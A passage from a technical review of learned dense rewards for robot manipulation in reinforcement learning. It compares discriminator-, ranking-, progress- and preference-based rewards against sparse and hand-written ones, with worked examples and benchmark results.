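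The two methods differ once the robot succeeds on its own. GAIL treats those successes as negative examples, so the discriminator learns to give good behaviour lower scores. If the robot matches the demonstrations exactly, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere and the log-odds are zero.

Tsao and colleagues built a version of GAIL for LIBERO that isolates this difference. Successes from the first 20 episodes replaced demonstrations, every later episode counted as a negative example, and the robot also received the sparse reward. The discriminator had the same design and training procedure as the one in their own method. This version still did worse than their method, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from adding new successes to the positive examples as the policy improves.

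Failures were also useful. On the Robomimic task of moving a can, Tsao and colleagues mixed successful episodes into the negative examples. The robot learned faster when more of the negative examples were real failures. Part of this effect may come from the size of the learned reward, however. If half the negative examples are successes, a ratio of 3 shrinks to 3/(0.5 × 3 + 0.5) = 1.5, and no ratio can exceed 2. The learned reward then has less influence relative to the sparse one, as well as containing less information about failure.

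### Ranking episodes and counting visits

Two earlier methods also build a dense reward from the sparse reward and the robot's own experience.

The first, SORS, comes from *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021). It ranks the robot's episodes by their sparse return and trains a model to give better episodes a higher total reward. The formula is the same one Müller and Kudenko used to compare images, with an episode's total reward in place of an image's score. The learned reward then replaces the sparse one. Memarian and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible episodes in the same order, again assuming deterministic transitions.

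When outcomes depend on chance, a learned reward can rank them correctly and still favor the worse policy. In the earlier example, successes after 100 and 200 steps had sparse returns of 0.37 and 0.13. A policy that always succeeds in 200 steps is therefore slightly better than one that succeeds in 100 steps 30% of the time and otherwise fails, which averages 0.11. A learned reward that gives 10 for the fast success, 1 for the slow one and 0 for failure keeps the outcomes in the same order, but it gives the unreliable policy an average of 3 and the reliable one only 1.

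Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated locomotion tasks, where they gave the usual dense reward only every 20 steps. SORS learned faster than the delayed reward on all six, and on five it did about as well as the original dense reward or better. But rewards every 20 steps give episodes many different returns to rank. With a reward only for completing a manipulation task, all failures tie at zero and successes differ only through discounting. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that there is no ranking to learn from if the robot never succeeds, and success visitation matching has the same limitation.

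The second method, SASR, gets around the problem by adding randomness. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a state's success rate,

N_S / (N_S + N_F),

where N_S and N_F count its appearances in successful and failed episodes. In continuous spaces, nearby states contribute to the counts too. SASR draws the learned reward at random from a Beta distribution around this rate. After one success and three failures, the draws average 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.18. After 100 successes and 300 failures, they average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a state the robot has never visited, the average is 0.5, while for one it has seen only in eight failures it is 0.1. Even before the first success, SASR therefore rewards the robot for trying something new.

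Ma and colleagues compared SASR with SAC, the learning algorithm underneath it, on four simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows the average return under the sparse reward:

| Task | SAC with sparse reward | SASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 156.5 | 170.2 |
| Sliding | 0.7 | 132.3 |
| Pushing | 0.0 | 167.1 |
| Picking and placing | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The figures are returns rather than success rates, so their sizes can't be compared across tasks. But SASR helped little on reaching, which SAC could already learn, and a lot on the tasks where SAC got almost no reward.

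In the LIBERO and RoboCasa experiments of Tsao and colleagues, SORS and SASR both did worse than success visitation matching. SORS may have done worse because it constrains only an episode's total reward, so the model can put that reward on the wrong steps. SASR may have done worse because it scores states without considering the action, or because its random rewards are less useful to a pretrained policy that already succeeds sometimes. No experiment separates these explanations. The test setup also differed from the original ones. Memarian and colleagues and Ma and colleagues trained policies from scratch, while Tsao and colleagues started from a pretrained policy and added the sparse reward to the SORS reward instead of using the SORS reward alone.

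### Rewards that work on new objects

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trained a discriminator on successes and failures before success visitation matching did, and used it to build a reward that could train a new policy on objects the robot had not handled before. A GAIL reward is unsuitable for this because, by the end of training, its discriminator can no longer distinguish the robot's behavior from the expert's. The *DrS* discriminator avoids this problem because successes and failures remain different however good the policy gets.

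DrS also needs to know which stage of the task the robot has reached. For picking and placing, simple checks detect whether the gripper holds the object, whether the object is near the goal, and whether everything has stopped moving. Each stage k has its own discriminator. Its positive examples are episodes that got beyond stage k, and its negative examples are those that didn't. The reward is

r = k + ⅓ · tanh(Dₖ(next state)),

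where Dₖ is the discriminator's raw score, which can be any number, and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. Before the grasp, when k = 0, the reward lies between −0.33 and 0.33. After the grasp it lies between 0.67 and 1.33. Reaching a later stage therefore always earns more than staying in an earlier one, and the discriminator tells the robot how to get there.

Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of ManiSkill objects and used them to train new policies from scratch on another:

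| Task | Objects for learning the reward | New objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking and placing | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turning a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Opening a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

Mu and colleagues compared DrS with a "semi-sparse" reward equal to the stage number, which gives more guidance than a reward for completion alone. The semi-sparse reward had limited success within the training budget, and DrS beat it on all three tasks. DrS performed about as well as ManiSkill's hand-written rewards on picking and placing and on faucets, but not on cabinet doors. The choice of tasks somewhat favoured dense rewards, because the researchers left out single-door cabinets, which a robot can easily learn to open from a sparse reward by kicking the side.

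The reward needed stages to be reusable. With two stages instead of three, it still worked on new objects, but training took longer. The one-stage version failed on new objects, as did GAIL combined with stage information, even though both had reached success rates similar to full DrS on the original objects. A reward can therefore train the policy that develops alongside it and still fail to train another from scratch.

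The advantage of DrS over the semi-sparse reward can't be attributed to the form of the reward alone. DrS also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per type of task, which came from an already trained policy, and all the practice on the first set of objects. The saving in human effort is clearer. ManiSkill's hand-written reward for cabinet doors took its developers over a month and has more than 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers. The stage checks for DrS took seven lines and one adjustable number.

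## Do rewards learned from demonstrations and video beat the sparse reward?

Success visitation matching can't start until the robot has succeeded once, and DrS requires a hand-written check for each stage. A video of the task done properly avoids both problems. Later frames are usually closer to completion than earlier ones, so a frame's position in the video roughly measures progress.

Robots trained on rewards learned from such videos have usually learned faster than robots trained on the sparse reward, and some have learned tasks on which the others made no progress. But these comparisons are less evenly matched than the LIBERO experiments with success visitation matching, because the videos contain information that the sparse reward lacks.

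### Turning a video into a reward

A progress model estimates what fraction of the task the robot has completed. To train one, researchers take a successful demonstration with T frames and label frame t with

progress = t / T.

In a 200-frame video of the bowl task, frame 50 gets the label 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. The network's input is one frame, or all the frames so far, usually with a written instruction. It learns to predict the label. Over many demonstrations, differences in speed average out. If one person grasps the bowl 30% of the way through the video and another grasps it 50% of the way through, the network learns to predict about 0.4 for the grasp.

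The reward can be the predicted progress itself or its change since the previous step. The choice matters when the robot stalls. A robot that hovers over the bowl for 100 steps at a predicted progress of 0.4 collects a total reward of 40 from the prediction and nothing from the change. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the prediction but subtracts 1 at every step until the robot succeeds. Hovering at 0.4 then earns −0.6 per step, and waiting at any predicted progress below 1 lowers the total reward.

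Other methods use the order of frames differently. Rank2Reward learns to predict which of two frames came later and combines this with adversarial training like GAIL's. TimeRewarder predicts how far apart two frames are in time. GVL needs no training on robot data. It shuffles the frames, prompts a general-purpose VLM to estimate the progress shown in each one, and puts the estimates back in order. If the frames were not shuffled, the VLM could output steadily rising numbers without using the images.

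Time is an imperfect measure of progress. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) show an expert policy that moves away from a drawer before closing it. A reward learned from that policy would encourage the robot to do the same. They also point out that demonstrations leave the reward undefined in states the expert never visits, and a robot learning from scratch spends much of its early training in such states.

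### How much progress is a failure?

A robot in training fails often, so a reward model that has seen only successes must also score failures. Failed attempts are hard to label for training. If the arm carries the bowl halfway to the plate and drops it on the floor, the t/T rule would wrongly label the last frame 1. Labelling every frame 0 would also be wrong, since the reach and the grasp were good. A person could label the frames by hand, but this takes a lot of work because progress may rise and fall several times in one attempt.

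*ReWiND* (2025) makes artificial failures by playing a demonstration video forward to some point and then reversing it, so that its progress labels rise and then fall. If the bowl video runs to frame 120 of 200 and then back to frame 60, the label rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.3. The network learns that a robot can lose progress, and nobody has to record a failure. But the rewound video shows the arm carrying the bowl back the way it came, which looks quite different from the arm dropping it.

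A reward model can learn from preferences between attempts at a task, without a score for each attempt. For example, if one attempt succeeded and another failed, the model can learn from the fact that the first was better. Robometer, the reward model of Liang and colleagues, uses both preferences and rewound video.

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produces failures in a physics simulator instead. Its program divides picking and placing into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. It then disturbs one phase, for example by shifting the grasp so that the fingers close on air, switching off collision avoidance, or rotating the gripper during the move so that the object falls. The program detects the phases from the simulator's state, so it can label every step automatically. If the object falls, the label climbs until the drop and then decays. If the arm hits something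 and recovers, the label dips and then rises. Fang and colleagues generated 12,000 episodes this way and added episodes from existing datasets to reach 27,000.

### How Robometer works

Robometer's training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Most show successes, but Liang and colleagues also include more than 140,000 recordings from datasets of mixed quality. They start from a pretrained VLM with about four billion parameters and train it to make three predictions, each with its own loss:

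total loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss.

The progress loss uses the t/T labels of successful demonstrations. Robometer divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. A label between two bin centres is split between those bins. If the nearest centres are 0.4 and 0.5, for example, a label of 0.47 becomes 30% on the first bin and 70% on the second. The progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. When an image could show either an early or a late stage, the model can assign probability to both, which it couldn't do if it predicted a single number.

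The success loss trains the model to predict whether the task is complete in each frame. Human operators often keep recording after they finish, so the last frame doesn't reliably show when the robot succeeded. Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each source and set a typical finishing point, between 70% and 100% of the way through. Frames that show a completed task are rare, so the loss gives them extra weight.

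For the preference loss, the model watches two videos and predicts which one better follows the instruction. If it gives the right video a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log(0.9), or 0.11. If it gives the right video only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The pairs come from three sources:

- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different amounts of partial progress
- videos of two different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction wins and the other gets a progress label of 0
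- a demonstration and a rewound version of it.

Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. Robometer uses failed attempts without progress scores only in the preference loss, so it doesn't have to label them.

While a robot trains on a task, Robometer takes a single video and returns progress and success for each frame. The robot never receives the preference as a reward, but the preferences can still improve the progress and success estimates because all three predictions share one network. Liang and colleagues also trained a version that scored each video separately and compared the scores, using the formula that Müller and Kudenko applied to images. It was much worse at ranking attempts than the model that processes both videos together.

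### Does failure data improve the reward?

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Liang and colleagues trained three smaller versions on LIBERO. The first learned only progress, from 1,709 successful demonstrations. The second also learned preferences from the same demonstrations. The third added 1,929 failed attempts to the second's training data. The researchers tested all three on recordings from LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 tasks not used in their training.

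| Training | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's τ) | Average gap in final reward between success and failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Kendall's τ compares the model's ranking of the attempts with the true one. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 if the ranking is random. Without ties, 0.63 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.92 means 96%.

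On successful videos, the progress-only version's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the time in the video. But it gave failures nearly as much reward at the end as successes. A high correlation on demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a reward will be useful for training, since the reward must also distinguish failure from success.

The third version had more than twice as many recordings as the others, so some of its advantage could come from the amount of data. But the pattern also appeared with the full dataset. Liang and colleagues recorded 976 attempts at three universities, in scenes that were new to the model. On these, τ was about 0.3 with progress only, just over 0.5 with preferences, and 0.64 with failed attempts as well. The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.66, but its tables and the results for individual robots support 0.64.

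Artificial failures, made by rewinding videos, also helped. When Liang and colleagues left them out, τ on the new scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Leaving out the pairs with failed or poor attempts lowered it only to 0.59. Rewinding provides an example of lost progress for every task in the dataset, even those with no recorded failure, though the examples may be unrealistic.

The pretrained VLM was essential. A ReWiND-style network trained on the same million recordings scored 0.01 on the new scenes, no better than chance. GVL scored 0.19, and RoboReward, another VLM fine-tuned to judge robot videos, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, so its lead over RoboReward came more from its larger dataset than from its training method.

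### Training robots with Robometer

A reward that ranks recorded attempts well doesn't necessarily train a better policy, so Liang and colleagues used the LIBERO versions of Robometer to train policies from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, closing a top drawer and closing a microwave. They trained with each reward five times and tested the policy in 25 episodes after every 5,000 training steps. With the version trained on failures, the robot needed only a quarter to a half as many steps as with the sparse reward. It also learned faster than with either of the other versions, so better rankings did lead to faster learning on these tasks.

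Liang and colleagues chose these two tasks because the sparse reward eventually leads to almost 100% success on both. This makes it easy to compare learning speed, but leaves little room for a higher final success rate. It also limits the comparison to tasks where a robot can find its first success by chance. Both tasks involve pushing something shut, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require grasping.

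A second comparison used offline reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings without practicing. The robot was an SO-101, a type of arm that was not in Robometer's training data. The data for putting bread in an oven comprised 30 successful and 45 failed recordings. The data for putting a red bowl on a blue plate comprised 20 successes and 15 failures, plus the same numbers for each of two other tasks in the same cluttered scene. Liang and colleagues trained policies with the sparse reward, RoboReward and Robometer, and tested each in 20 attempts. Policies trained with Robometer had, on average, 2.4 times the success rate of those trained with the better of the other two rewards on each task.

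The comparison uses each reward's best result across discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Robometer worked best with 0.9, where a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its value, compared with 61% at 0.99. At 0.9, a sparse reward at the end of an episode would have almost no effect on the early actions. A progress reward gives feedback within a few steps, so the robot can ignore the distant future, where its estimates are least reliable. The robot can also learn from the good part of a failed recording, such as a clean grasp before a drop, and combine it with the ending of another recording.

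In this experiment, RoboReward did about as well as the sparse reward. It scores from 1 to 5, so the reward stays the same for long stretches, and it often gave poor attempts high scores. A dense reward learned from a large dataset can therefore fail to improve on a sparse one, even when it comes from a similar VLM.

Liang and colleagues also used DSRL to improve π₀ on a physical arm. When the task was to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% after 10,000 steps, or about 45 minutes, while RoboReward reached 55%. On a two-stage task, putting a toy corn cob in a pot and then putting on the lid, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward brought no improvement.

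No robot in these online experiments trained on the sparse reward alone. The reward models also detected success, which RoboReward did badly. During training, it detected 6 successes correctly and 45 falsely, many of them when the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer detected 18 successes, all correctly. Part of Robometer's advantage over RoboReward must come from this accuracy rather than from guiding the robot during an attempt. Accurate detection is also useful in itself on a physical robot, because a person still has to reset the scene but no longer has to judge each attempt.

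### Dividing the task into stages

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, made one of the broadest comparisons between learned, sparse and hand-written rewards. Their method, STDR, uses a VLM to split 30 demonstrations of a task into K stages. One network then learns to recognise the current stage k, counting from 0, and another learns the progress p within it. Until the robot succeeds, the reward is

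r = k/K + p/K.

If the bowl task has four stages and the robot is halfway through the third, the reward is 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. Success earns a reward of 1. The VLM processes only the demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to wait for it during training.

Demonstrations show only successes, so Yang and colleagues added several safeguards. They use rewound video for the progress network. If an image looks very different from the demonstrations, the stage resets to 0 and the progress estimate can also fall to 0. For tasks that need a grasp, the robot can't move on to a later stage until another network detects a firm grip. Without this check, robots on two Meta-World tasks often moved towards the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

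Yang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight Meta-World tasks, three ManiSkill tasks and three Franka Kitchen tasks, with four runs each. They compared STDR with the sparse reward, a hand-written dense reward, and two earlier learned rewards, VIP and LIV, which score how closely the current image resembles the goal. STDR beat VIP and LIV on all 14 tasks. It matched or beat the hand-written reward on several of the harder Meta-World tasks and beat it in Franka Kitchen, though Yang and colleagues wrote the Franka Kitchen reward themselves because no official one existed.

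The ManiSkill results show how much the answer depends on the comparison. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes, using the best saved copy of each policy:

| Method | Pulling a cube | Pushing a cube | Picking up a cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse reward | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| LIV | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Imitation of the 30 demonstrations | 12.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
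| Hand-written dense reward | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

STDR beat the sparse reward by a wide margin on all three tasks. It did as well as the hand-written reward on pulling and pushing, but much worse on picking up the cube. The hand-written reward uses exact positions from the simulator, while STDR estimates the grasp from images in which the gripper takes up only a small area. LIV, another learned dense reward, did hardly better than the sparse reward.

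The stages and the progress estimate both mattered. On two Meta-World tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, rewarding only the stages made learning slower and more variable between runs. Rewarding overall progress without stages lowered the final success rate. For a physical robot, Yang and colleagues checked only that the reward rose in videos of successes and stayed low in videos of failures. They did not train a policy on the robot.

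### Copying a hand-written reward

Rewarding DINO instead learns from hand-written dense rewards. Krack and colleagues collected 770 episodes from simulated tasks, mostly from Meta-World+, that already had these rewards. The episodes mix expert and random behaviour, so they cover many states that demonstrations would miss. A small network takes two camera images and a description of the goal and outputs a score. It learns from pairs of moments in the same task, using Müller and Kudenko's formula with the difference in scores halved. The hand-written reward, rather than a VLM, determines which moment in each pair is better. The network learns only the order of the rewards, so the tasks can use different reward scales.

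Krack and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on eight of the tasks, for up to a million steps each. They added a shaping reward to the sparse reward, using the network's score as the potential function, and compared this with the sparse reward alone and with the hand-written dense reward. The robot learned a few tasks, such as closing a window, from the sparse reward alone. It learned most of the others only with a dense reward, and it did not learn the assembly task with any of the rewards.

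This result supports dense rewards in general more than it supports learning them. The network was trained on the hand-written reward for all eight tasks, so it added no new knowledge about how to do them. The result does show that ordinary camera images can replace the exact object positions the formula needs, which a physical robot would require. The network was less reliable on a new task. It had learned to score opening a drawer, but when Krack and colleagues tested it on closing one, it ranked only 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 93% on familiar tasks. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the hand-written reward for closing is almost sparse and gives random movements no meaningful order. On expert episodes, Kendall's τ fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

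### Smaller gains and other baselines

Fang and colleagues tested DenseReward on an already competent policy, π₀ fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations. They then improved the policy with reinforcement learning, using either the sparse reward alone or the sparse reward plus DenseReward. The robot chose five actions at a time and received a progress score after each group, multiplied by 5 divided by the maximum episode length. In an episode of at most 300 steps, it could receive 60 scores, each multiplied by 1/60, so their total could not exceed the reward of 1 for finishing.

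Fang and colleagues tested each saved policy in 500 attempts and describe the results as "competitive or improved" compared with the sparse reward. This result is much weaker than those from training from scratch, although DenseReward predicted progress far more accurately than other models on their own test data. Its average error was 0.08, against 0.23 for the next best model and 0.37 for Robometer, which did worse than a VLM with no robot training. This may be because the test's labels make progress decay in a particular way after a failure, a convention Robometer never learned. Accuracy on one group's labels may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a reward is for training.

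*TimeRewarder* (2025) reported nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks after 200,000 steps per task. It beat earlier learned rewards and the benchmark's hand-written dense reward in both speed and final success. Together with STDR's results on Meta-World, this suggests that learned rewards can outperform hand-written ones, at least on a benchmark where the quality of the hand-written rewards varies as much as McLean and colleagues found.

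*ReWiND* reported beating its baselines twofold in simulation and improving pretrained policies fivefold on a real two-armed robot. The fivefold figure compares policies before and after training, so the sparse reward might have produced some of the same improvement. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew (2025) learned a progress reward from first-person videos of people in kitchens and used it for offline learning on a real robot. It did better than other learned visual rewards, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would beat a sparse one.

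### Faster learning or higher success?

Robometer's experiment on LIBERO-90 is the clearest evidence that a learned reward speeds up learning, because the sparse reward led to nearly the same final success. Its offline experiment is evidence that a learned reward leads to higher success from the same data. In that experiment, the robot could not practise further, so a slower method could not catch up.

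STDR and Rewarding DINO also produced higher success rates, but only within a fixed training budget. A final score of zero doesn't show that the sparse reward would never work. In the earlier example, random movement completed the bowl task once in 160,000 episodes. A million steps is only 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, so the robot would have a 3% chance of seeing even one success. Nearly every run would score zero, even if the robot could learn well from a few successes. With a million steps, the learned reward is clearly better. These experiments can't show whether it eventually leads to a better policy.

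The starting policy explains much of the variation in results. STDR and Rewarding DINO trained robots from scratch and had their biggest advantages on tasks where the sparse reward produced almost no successes. DenseReward started from a policy that could already do many of the tasks, and helped less.

The learned rewards also drew on more information than the sparse reward. STDR used 30 demonstrations of every task. Robometer's LIBERO version was trained on more than 3,600 attempts at tasks similar to the two test tasks, though not on the test tasks themselves. Rewarding DINO used a formula that an engineer had written for each task. The robots trained on the sparse reward had only the success check. Some of the difference must come from this extra information, and the rest from giving it to the robot as a reward at each step.

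STDR's imitation baseline helps separate the two. It used the same 30 demonstrations and succeeded in at most 13% of attempts, so the demonstrations were not enough without practice. But Yang and colleagues did not train a robot with both the demonstrations and the sparse reward. The Robomimic experiments of Tsao and colleagues did include such a robot, and the learned rewards still performed far better. Those rewards came from discriminators, though, and none of the experiments above included the same test with a progress model.

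## Does a learned reward emphasise the states that matter most?

In the bowl task, the robot spends most of its 200 steps moving through empty air, where it can easily correct small errors, and only a few steps closing its fingers on the bowl. Learned rewards might work well because they concentrate reward on decisive moments like the grasp. The rewards that Tsao and colleagues plotted on LIBERO fit this idea, since they are high near the bowl and low near the drawer. But several common types of learned reward won't single out these moments, because nothing in their training makes them do so.

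### What makes a state critical

A critical state is one in which the choice of action changes the chance of success a great deal. Write V(s) for the chance of success if the robot follows its current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) for the chance if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

is the advantage of the action. A state is critical if its best action has a large advantage.

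Suppose the gripper is above the bowl and the robot's usual grasp holds 40% of the time. If the grasp holds, the chance of success rises to 0.85. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.10 rather than zero, because a second attempt might still work. The chance of success before the grasp is therefore 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40. A better grasp angle that holds 90% of the time would raise this to 0.775, so its advantage is about 0.38. Moving the gripper a centimetre to one side when it is halfway to the bowl has an advantage of almost zero.

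*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures how critical a state is by how much Q varies between actions. It distinguishes critical states from bottlenecks, which are states that every successful episode passes through. For example, a robot that has to move a bowl must carry it through the air, but if its grip is firm, almost any smooth movement will work, so the states along the way are bottlenecks but not critical.

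Which states are critical also depends on the policy. If the robot nearly always drops the bowl on the way to the plate, even a firm grasp might lead to success only 10% of the time, and a failed grasp never would. The better angle would then raise the chance of success only from 4% to 9%. The grasp becomes critical as the robot gets better at carrying the bowl. Once the robot always uses the better angle, its usual action is the best one, so the gap between the two closes.

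A measure that compares all possible actions would still count the grasp as critical at that point. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, which seems harmless even though a driver who suddenly turned the wheel could hit a wall. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on what the driver currently does.

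### What different rewards pay for the grasp

A reward equal to the change in V is +0.45 if the grasp holds and −0.30 if it fails. With the robot's usual grasp, this averages zero. With the better angle, it averages 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.375, which is the advantage of that angle. During free motion, the reward is close to zero.

If each step t of a T-step demonstration is labelled with progress t/T, the label rises by 0.005 at every step of a 200-step demonstration, whether the fingers are closing on a bowl or crossing empty space. An operator who spends 40 steps on the grasp gives it 20% of the total progress, but that share reflects the operator's caution rather than the grasp's effect on success. Failed grasps also have no progress label.

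A discriminator gives a third pattern. In 100 episodes, the first grasp holds in 40, and 34 of those episodes succeed. It fails in the other 60, and 6 of those succeed. A firm first grasp therefore appears in 34 of the 40 successful episodes and 6 of the 60 unsuccessful episodes. The ratio of these two rates is 8.5, so the log-odds for a firm grasp are +2.14. For a failed grasp they are −1.79.

| Moment | Change in chance of success | Change in t/T label | Discriminator's log-odds |
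| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving towards the bowl | about 0 | +0.005 | 0 |
| Grasp holds | +0.45 | +0.005 | +2.14 |
| Grasp fails | −0.30 | no label | −1.79 |
| Carrying the bowl | about 0 | +0.005 | +2.14 |

The discriminator separates good grasps from bad ones, but it gives as much reward for each step of carrying as for the grasp itself. A network could learn any of these three rewards, so the emphasis on the grasp depends on what researchers train the network to predict, not on whether the reward is learned.

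A progress model trained on labels that rise evenly over time can still predict a drop in progress when the robot makes a mistake. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these drops to train a physical arm, with a person taking over when the robot goes wrong. If the person rescues the episode, the sparse reward credits the robot's mistake along with the rescue. The paper's method, PACT, trains a progress model on t/T labels from 20 demonstrations per task. Where predicted progress drops before the person steps in, PACT can lower the estimated value of the robot's actions. Average success on five tasks rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. PACT also trains the policy to copy the person's corrections, so the gain may not come from better credit assignment alone.

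### What preferences leave open

When a reward model learns from preferences between clips, its loss depends only on each clip's total reward. A five-step clip with rewards of 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 has the same total as one with 0.4 at every step, so preferences between whole clips give no basis for choosing one way of dividing the reward over the other. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that most methods then use the model to reward single steps, although its training constrained only the totals.

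Preferences between whole episodes of the bowl task can't be used to tell the sparse reward from the change in V. Under the sparse reward, a success totals 1 and a failure 0. V starts at 0.40 and ends at 1 after a success or 0 after a failure, so its changes total 0.60 or −0.40. A success scores 1 more than a failure under either reward, so both predict the same preferences, even though the change in V gives a large reward at the grasp and the sparse reward gives none there.

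Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited comparisons of whole episodes determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping, with a potential that is the same in every starting state. The comparisons also don't determine the rewards for steps the robot can never reach. Such shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but a robot with limited practice may learn much faster from one of these rewards than from another.

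Comparing fragments of every length, down to single steps, would remove the ambiguity in the learned reward if data were unlimited and people's errors followed the model's formula exactly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that when all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no preference, but it can change the best policy if episodes vary in length.

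In practice, a learned reward can be nearly flat. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a standard preference model on Meta-World tasks and found that it gave almost the same reward at every step of a clip. On a peg-unplugging task, most of its rewards lay around 0.4 to 0.5 on a normalised scale, while over 40% of the hand-written rewards were below 0.05. A nearly flat reward can still achieve a low loss because small differences add up over a clip. If the preferred clip's reward is 0.06 higher per step over 50 steps, its total is 3 points higher, and the model gives the correct preference a probability of 95%.

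The result could be different if people judge decisions rather than outcomes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes two clips that collect the same reward, one showing good decisions and the other bad ones. People probably prefer the clip with good decisions. If they do so consistently, the model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The optimal advantage matches the average reward from shaping with V\*.

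This is the best theoretical reason to expect a reward learned from preferences to emphasise critical states, but it requires preferences that reflect judgements of decisions. In many robot experiments they don't, because a program labels as preferred whichever clip has more hand-written reward. Approximation error may also let a robot collect reward by going round in a loop, if the learned value of the best action in some states is above zero when it should be exactly zero.

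Taranovic and colleagues avoid dividing the credit at all. Their method, PAWS, trains the policy to imitate recorded actions and gives every action in a clip the same weight,

exp(A(clip) / λ),

where A(clip) is the clip's total estimated advantage and λ controls how strongly the method favours good clips. With λ = 1, a clip that leads another by one point counts 2.7 times as much. PAWS outperformed existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion, so a robot can learn well from preferences without any emphasis within a clip.

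### Hindsight PRIOR: importance from a world model

An earlier paper, *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024), uses a world model to guess which steps matter. The world model is a transformer trained to predict the next state from the states and actions so far, and it assigns each earlier step an attention weight when it makes a prediction. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps with the most weight are also the ones that influence a person's judgement.

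Let αₜ be the attention weight of step t, with the weights in a clip adding up to 1, and let G be the clip's total predicted reward. The method, Hindsight PRIOR, gives each step a target reward of αₜG. It adds a redistribution loss to the usual preference loss:

λ · average of (rₜ − αₜG)²,

where rₜ is the predicted reward for step t. If G is 10 over 50 steps, a step with 10% of the attention has a target of 1, compared with 0.2 for a step with an equal share.

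Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six Meta-World tasks, with preferences generated by a program. They report recovering about 20% more reward than earlier methods, a figure based on the success rate during training relative to a policy trained on the hand-written reward. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on average, and four earlier methods scored 0.53 to 0.56. It improved on the score of PEBBLE, the method it builds on, from 0.40 to 0.55 for opening a window but only from 0.62 to 0.65 for opening a door.

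In one ablation, Verma and Metcalf kept the extra loss but gave every step the same weight, so the loss pushed all rewards in a clip towards their average. The robot did about as well as with PEBBLE and worse than with the attention weights, so the weights contribute something beyond the extra loss. The result doesn't show that the weights emphasise the right steps, because Verma and Metcalf did not try the same weights in shuffled order.

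Their other ablations say less about emphasis:

- Amplifying the weights brought no improvement. But the formula rescales them to between 0 and 1 and then applies a softmax, so the largest weight can be at most 2.7 times the smallest. If the original weights were more uneven than that, the change flattened them.
- A different loss, which taught the reward model about the environment's dynamics without redistributing reward, also improved on PEBBLE, though by less. Some of the benefit may come from learning the dynamics.
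- With a very large λ, which drowned out the preferences, the robot learned nothing. The redistribution loss contains no information about the goal, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it perfectly.

The redistribution loss can also train the model to reward mistakes, because every target in a clip has the same sign as the clip's total. If the total is +5 and the moment when the robot drops the bowl has 20% of the attention, the target for that moment is +1. The preference loss may counteract this.

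### Importance from a demonstration

Gao and colleagues took the weights from a single expert demonstration instead. Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), finds the closest match in the demonstration for each state and action in a clip. If dₜ is the distance to that match, the weight is

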